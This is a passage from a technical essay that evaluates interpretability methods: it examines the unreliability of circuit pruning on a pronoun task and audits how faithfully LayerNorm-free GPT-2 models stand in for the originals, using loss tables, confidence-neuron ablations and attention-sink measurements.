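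The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The pruning data included only sentences in which the two people had different genders. On those sentences, a circuit gives the same answer whether it matches the first person's gender or chooses the opposite of the second person's. If Peter replaces Mia, the first rule still gives "him" but the second gives "her".

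The full model got 89 percent of the different-gender sentences right and 81 percent of the same-gender ones, so it can't have relied only on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different seeds, 77 reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits followed the second rule and gave the right answer on same-gender sentences a probability close to zero, while others did much better. Changing only the seed therefore produced circuits with opposite behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

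This resembles the simplified bracket models that matched their original only on familiar patterns. It is worse in that a researcher who ran the pruning once would have a small, readable circuit and no sign that another run would produce a conflicting one. Running the pruning many times and testing every circuit on inputs left out of it would at least reveal the disagreement.

### Stricter ablations

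The author blames the pruning for these failures and says they are weak evidence about whether sparse training is a good idea. The evidence supports this, since every comparison was between a sparse model and its own pruned version. The failures also don't transfer directly to Gao and colleagues' published circuits, because the replication set deleted nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues used averages. The author now suspects that averages would have been more faithful, but that the circuit would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

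Another reply proposed a stricter test. If the nodes outside a circuit don't matter, the behaviour should survive when researchers delete any selection of them, not just all of them. In the example with four nodes, deleting only the −4 node gives a total of −1, and deleting only the −6 node gives +1. The preferred word depends on which node they delete, so the claim that both are irrelevant fails. Researchers can choose the selections at random or train an adversary to look for the most damaging ones.

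An adversary needs some restrictions, because a powerful one can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting small random effects on particular inputs. One restriction, suggested in the reply, is to make the adversary choose one set of deletions for a whole batch of examples. A circuit that survives has still been tested only on the inputs in that batch.

Pruning can also give misleading results by changing the effect of normalisation. When most nodes are gone, the residual stream is smaller, so the final normalisation layer divides it by a smaller number. If that number falls from 4 to 1, a contribution of 0.5 to the right answer has the same effect as a contribution of 2 in the full model. A few weak nodes can then appear to contribute as much as many nodes do in the full model. The replication prevented this by using divisors recorded from the full model in the pruned one. The circuits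 needed to reach a given loss became much larger. On the same-gender sentences, circuits from the larger of two models did better than before, but circuits from the smaller one did worse.

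## A worked audit: GPT-2 without LayerNorm

The divisors that can distort a pruned circuit come from the model's normalisation layers. Heimersheim (2024) removed all of these layers from the smallest GPT-2 in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. A year later, Baroni and colleagues removed them from all four sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters. Baroni and colleagues also published enough measurements of the originals, the fine-tuned controls and the LayerNorm-free models for an outsider to check how far these last can stand in for the originals.

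In a forum post announcing the models, Baroni and colleagues call them "drop-in replacements" for interpretability work, but in their paper they advise using them with caution. Heimersheim expected from the start that the smallest model "will not have the exact same internal mechanisms" (*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, 2024), but did not mind, because the aim was a readable model for studying language models in general.

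### What LayerNorm does and how to remove it

At each token, LayerNorm turns the residual stream x into

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x, and γ and β are learned. Researchers can merge everything except the division by σ into the neighbouring weights without changing the output.

Suppose two attention heads each add 6 to the stream in the direction that favours the right answer, and the final divisor is 4. The answer's score is 12/4 = 3, and an equal split credits each head with 1.5. Deleting one head shrinks the stream, which lowers the divisor, say to 3. The score is then 6/3 = 2, so deleting either head alone lowers the score by only 1, although together they supply 3.

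Heimersheim lists three resulting problems. Researchers can't read a component's effect on the output directly from what it writes. They can't split the network into separate paths without approximating LayerNorm. And they don't know whether LayerNorm does part of the computation, as it can in toy networks that have no other nonlinear step.

The replacement keeps the formula but fixes the divisor:

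FakeLN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ̄ + β

where σ̄ is an average of σ over many tokens. This could work because σ varies little from token to token, except at the first position and at markers for the end of a text, where it is much larger. Even so, fixing every divisor at once breaks the model beyond repair, so the layers have to go one at a time.

For GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues trained for 20 steps and then replaced the normalisation before the first MLP. They replaced another every two steps until all twelve MLPs were done. They then replaced the normalisation on the inputs to the attention queries and keys, then on the inputs to the values, and finally before the output scores, at step 104. Training continued to step 300. In Heimersheim's early runs, the loss typically jumped from 3.0 to about 3.5 after a removal and took 10 to 100 steps to recover.

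To make a single divisor suit every token, Baroni and colleagues added an auxiliary loss:

L_aux = λ × average of (σₜ − σ̂)²

where σₜ is the standard deviation of the final stream at token t and σ̂ is its average over ordinary tokens. An earlier version without this term worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models. Neither team added a term to keep the predictions close to the original's, although a reader of Heimersheim's post suggested one. The training objective therefore gives no direct protection to the original's outputs or mechanisms.

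### Two ways to read the loss match

The fine-tuned controls used the same learning-rate schedule but had no auxiliary loss. The Pile is a large, varied collection of text. Its filtered version leaves out every passage containing a token that appears in the Pile but not in OpenWebText, the training text.

| Model | Version | OpenWebText | The Pile | The Pile, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | original | 3.101 | 2.845 | 2.790 |
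| Small | control | 3.013 | 2.851 | 2.811 |
| Small | LayerNorm-free | 3.080 | 2.885 | 2.876 |
| Medium | original | 2.815 | 2.516 | 2.539 |
| Medium | control | 2.739 | 2.575 | 2.572 |
| Medium | LayerNorm-free | 2.764 | 2.658 | 2.635 |
| Large | original | 2.662 | 2.532 | 2.435 |
| Large | control | 2.624 | 2.623 | 2.507 |
| Large | LayerNorm-free | 2.638 | 2.750 | 2.516 |
| XL | original | 2.557 | 2.444 | 2.374 |
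| XL | control | 2.480 | 2.467 | 2.382 |
| XL | LayerNorm-free | 2.505 | 130.220 | 2.399 |

On OpenWebText, every LayerNorm-free model has lower loss than its original but higher loss than its control, which is the right comparison for measuring LayerNorm's contribution. In GPT-2 Small, removing LayerNorm raises loss by 0.067 nats relative to the control, and longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. Heimersheim estimated that a slightly smaller increase, 0.05 nats, is like shrinking a model from 117 to 93 million parameters with the same training compute.

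For a stand-in, the model to match is the original. GPT-2 Small's loss on OpenWebText differs from the original's by only −0.021, but that is the sum of two larger changes:

−0.021 = −0.088 (extra training) + 0.067 (removing LayerNorm)

On one dataset, the extra training masks the increase in loss from removing LayerNorm. On the filtered Pile, the extra training itself raises the loss by 0.021 nats and removing LayerNorm adds another 0.065, so the rewired model's loss is 0.086 nats higher than the original's. With a tolerance of 0.05 nats, the same model would count as matched on the first dataset but not on the filtered Pile.

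Neither paper reports the KL divergence from the original or how often the two models assign the highest probability to the same next token. The models are public, and anyone with a single GPU could measure both quantities.

### Three passages out of ten thousand

The 130.2 in the table is a real measurement. On the Pile, the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 XL has a mean loss more than fifty times the original's, but its median loss per token is 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original.

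The test used 10,000 passages, or about 10.2 million tokens. The total excess loss is therefore

(130.22 − 2.44) × 10.2 million ≈ 1.3 billion nats

Baroni and colleagues traced the whole excess loss to three passages containing about 3,070 tokens, or 0.03 percent of the test, so the average loss within them is roughly 420,000 nats per token. Some tokens had losses of up to 5 million nats. At 5 million nats each, 261 tokens, or one in 39,000, would account for the whole excess.

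The usual summaries of the tail don't show this. The range that covers 99.9 percent of tokens ends at 48.6 nats for the LayerNorm-free model and 43.0 for the original. If that range leaves out 0.05 percent of tokens at each end, all the failing tokens could lie beyond it.

The three passages come from a legal opinion, some Go code next to a political article, and a C++ file. In each, the failure began just after a line break, at a character such as a tab or a form feed, and then spread to ordinary text. In the legal opinion, common words such as "may" and "be" had losses above 1,000 nats. Most passages with unusual characters caused no such failure, so those characters alone can't explain it.

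The original can't fail this badly, because its final LayerNorm limits the size of the stream and therefore of the output scores. Without that limit, training can also push the scores up. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) prove in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* that once the right token has the highest score, making the final stream larger lowers the loss. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1 and the first is right, doubling both scores cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.13 nats. If the second is right, doubling them raises the loss from 1.31 to 2.13. A model that has learned to produce large scores therefore has a high loss on text it predicts wrongly. This may partly explain GPT-2 XL's failure, though nobody has traced that failure inside the network.

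Kanavalau and colleagues also removed every normalisation layer from GPT-2 XL, fading them all out together while an extra loss held the final stream at a fixed scale. Their model scored 2.65 on the Pile, so the severe failure depends on how one removes LayerNorm. The additional training alone can't explain the failure either, since the control scored 2.47.

Filtering the Pile brings the LayerNorm-free XL within 0.025 nats of the original. This is a sensible way to measure how much removing LayerNorm hurts performance on familiar kinds of text. But the filter removes every passage with a tab, and a sample of a million Pile passages contained 4.3 million tabs. This makes it a poor test of a stand-in, because it discards the inputs most likely to reveal a difference, including much computer code.

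### Neurons that survived but stopped working

LayerNorm's effect on confidence shows most clearly in a few neurons in the last MLP. These *confidence neurons* write large vectors in directions that have almost no direct effect on the token scores. But they lengthen the stream, which raises the final divisor and shrinks all the scores together. Suppose there are only two tokens, and one leads the other by 8 before the division. With a divisor of 4, the lead is 2 and the model gives the first token a probability of 0.88. If a confidence neuron raises the divisor to 5, the lead falls to 1.6 and the probability to 0.83, but the ranking stays the same.

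Baroni and colleagues found these neurons by looking for large output weights with nearly the same effect on every token's score. In GPT-2 Medium, the top three neurons were the same in the original, the control and the LayerNorm-free model. They then fixed each neuron at its average value. In the original, doing this to all three lowered the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, by over 3 percent, but changed the loss by only 0.1 percent. The effects were smaller in the control and absent in the LayerNorm-free model.

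Someone who matched the two models by their weights would wrongly conclude that these neurons do the same job in both or, after ablating them only in the LayerNorm-free model, that GPT-2 doesn't use them. The LayerNorm-free model has a fixed divisor, so the neurons have almost no way to affect its output. A reader of Heimersheim's post had predicted this problem in 2024.

The control shows that extra training also weakens the neurons. Baroni and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this, but they found that fine-tuning slightly reduced the set of directions that the output layer ignores, by almost the same amount with and without LayerNorm.

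Several other measurements changed as well, but the control figures are incomplete.

| Measurement | Original | Control | LayerNorm-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium: entropy of predictions (nats) | 2.86 | not reported | 2.53 |
| Medium: calibration error | about 0.019 | not reported | 0.034 |
| Medium: largest first-token norm | about 3,600 | about 3,600 | about 500 |
| Medium: attention-sink rate | 55.3% | not reported | 45.3% |
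| XL: entropy of predictions (nats) | 2.396 | 2.358 | 2.381 |
| XL: calibration error | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. (For the original GPT-2 Medium, the paper prints 0.0019 but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) The LayerNorm-free Medium is clearly more confident than the original and less well calibrated. The disabled neurons seem to explain only part of this, since ablating the top three in the original lowers entropy by about 0.09 nats, roughly a quarter of the 0.33-nat fall.

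The rewiring may not explain the whole fall in Medium's entropy. In XL, extra training lowered entropy by 0.038 nats, and the LayerNorm-free model ended up 0.023 nats above the control. Without a control figure for Medium, we can't tell how much of its overconfidence comes from removing LayerNorm.

When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three confidence neurons in the GPT-2 Small control, its entropy fell to match the LayerNorm-free model's, but a loss gap of about 0.06 nats remained. That is nearly the whole gap between the two models on the filtered Pile, so losing these neurons explains little of it. In slides for an April 2026 presentation, Baroni and colleagues still list the cause of the overconfidence as an open question.

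### Attention to the first token

The first-token result is easier to interpret. In the original and the control, the norm of the first token's stream rises from about 500 to 3,600 at one early layer. In the LayerNorm-free model, it stays between about 300 and 500 throughout. The control still has the spike, so extra training can't have removed it. The spike also disappeared in runs without the auxiliary loss, which rewards equal norms, so that loss isn't needed to remove it.

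Large first-token norms usually occur with *attention sinks*, heads that send much of their attention to the first token whatever it is. Baroni and colleagues found that the share of heads giving it at least 30 percent of their attention fell only from 55.3 percent in the original model to 45.3 percent in the one without LayerNorm, a small change compared with the collapse in norms. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) found that a strong sink can occur without large activations in another kind of transformer.

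The surviving sinks may not work as they did before. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced the sink in GPT-2-style models to an interaction between a learned bias in the queries, the first MLP's treatment of position, and structure in the keys. But models built without one of these three, whichever one it is, still develop sinks. Two networks can therefore produce the same sink rate with different circuits, and GPT-2 with LayerNorm and GPT-2 without it don't have the same rate.

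### Where the models look alike

The best evidence of a shared mechanism comes from GPT-2 Small and the Mary-and-John task. Baroni and colleagues used 480 prompts. They copied the residual stream, one layer and position at a time, from a normal run into a run with the names changed, and measured how much this restored the preference for the right name. The results across layers and positions looked very similar in the original, the control and the LayerNorm-free model.

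This suggests that information about the names sits in the same places at the same depths in all three models, but it doesn't show how the information got there. Patching the whole stream transfers everything the earlier layers wrote, so two models could use different heads and still produce the same plot. Baroni and colleagues ran the test to evaluate a patching method, and they give no numerical score for how closely the three patterns agree. The next step would be to patch individual heads, since researchers already know a good deal about this circuit in the original.

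### What became easier to measure

Removing LayerNorm makes *direct logit attribution*, a common method, exact. The method estimates how much a component contributes directly to a token's score by dividing the component's output by the recorded divisor. In the example with two heads, the estimate is 1.5 for each, but deleting one lowers the score by only 1, so the estimate is off by 50 percent. Baroni and colleagues found that the average error over all the attention heads in GPT-2 Small was 49 percent in the original, 58 percent in the control and zero in the LayerNorm-free model.

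The zero follows from the algebra, because with a fixed divisor a component's contribution no longer depends on the others. Each head in the example would then be worth 1.5, and the two contributions would add up to 3. This makes the LayerNorm-free model easier to study. But a head's exact contribution in that model does not give its exact effect in the original, where the direct effect can be found by subtracting the head's output and recalculating the final LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues did that calculation for every head to measure the error. Comparing the results head by head across the three models would have tested the stand-in directly, but they report only the average errors.

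The other expected gain did not appear. *Attribution patching* is a fast approximation to activation patching that uses the slope of the output to predict the effect of a swap:

estimated effect = slope × (new activation − old activation)

On the Mary-and-John prompts, the approximation was no more accurate in the LayerNorm-free model than in the control, although interpretability researchers had suspected LayerNorm of causing much of its error. The remaining errors probably come from the softmax in attention and from the MLPs, which the rewiring leaves in place.

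### The verdict, claim by claim

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A transformer of GPT-2's size can predict ordinary text nearly as well without normalisation | Accept | The rewired models do it |
| The original GPT-2 makes little use of LayerNorm | Reject | Its confidence neurons depend on it |
| The original and the stand-in make similar predictions on web text | Open | Only average losses are available |
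| GPT-2 XL and its stand-in behave alike on code and other unusual text | Reject | Three passages produce enormous losses |
| In GPT-2 Small, information about names sits at the same depths in both models | Accept for the tested prompts | Patching gave similar patterns |
| The same heads move that information | Open | Nobody has compared them |
| The stand-in shows how the original regulates its confidence | Reject | The neurons no longer work |
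| The stand-in shows how the original handles the first token | Reject | The norms and the sink rate both changed |
| The original lacks a circuit that is missing from the stand-in | Reject as an inference | Rewiring can disable a working mechanism |

The second claim is close to one that Baroni and colleagues made in the abstract of their 2025 paper, where they concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In the ICLR 2026 version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they say only that it is "not essential at inference" for comparable performance in these models. The revision is right, for the same reason that sparse training doesn't prove the closed attention edges were redundant.

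The most useful missing test is to ablate the same heads in the original, several controls and the LayerNorm-free model, and compare the effects. The effects are likely to differ because deleting a head from the original usually changes the final divisor, which can make up for part of the damage, as it did in the example where a loss of 1.5 became a loss of 1. A commenter on Heimersheim's post pointed out that LayerNorm contributes to this kind of self-repair. A model with fixed divisors can't repair itself this way, so its ablations may overstate how much the original depends on a component.

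Nobody seems to have published representation-similarity scores for these models either. Anyone who calculates them will need to take the earlier precaution against extreme tokens, because the first token has a huge norm in the original model.

Kanavalau and colleagues also made versions of GPT-2 that keep only the last normalisation layer, and these look more promising as stand-ins for questions about confidence. The confidence neurons could still work in them because the final divisor still varies, though no one has checked. Direct logit attribution would again be inexact, so the better stand-in depends on the claim. Having LayerNorm-free models from two different procedures also allows a further check, since a circuit that appears in only one of them is more likely to be a product of the rewiring.

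Heimersheim mentioned in 2024 that two researchers were already using the first LayerNorm-free model in unfinished work. No published study appears to have found a circuit in one of these models and then confirmed it in the original GPT-2. The closest later project is *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), which describes a GPT-2-sized model with a modified attention function. The team removed all 25 normalisation layers from this model by fine-tuning, and the loss rose by only 0.009 nats. They then made the normalisation-free network their "model of record", so their later findings are about that network and don't have to hold for the one it came from.
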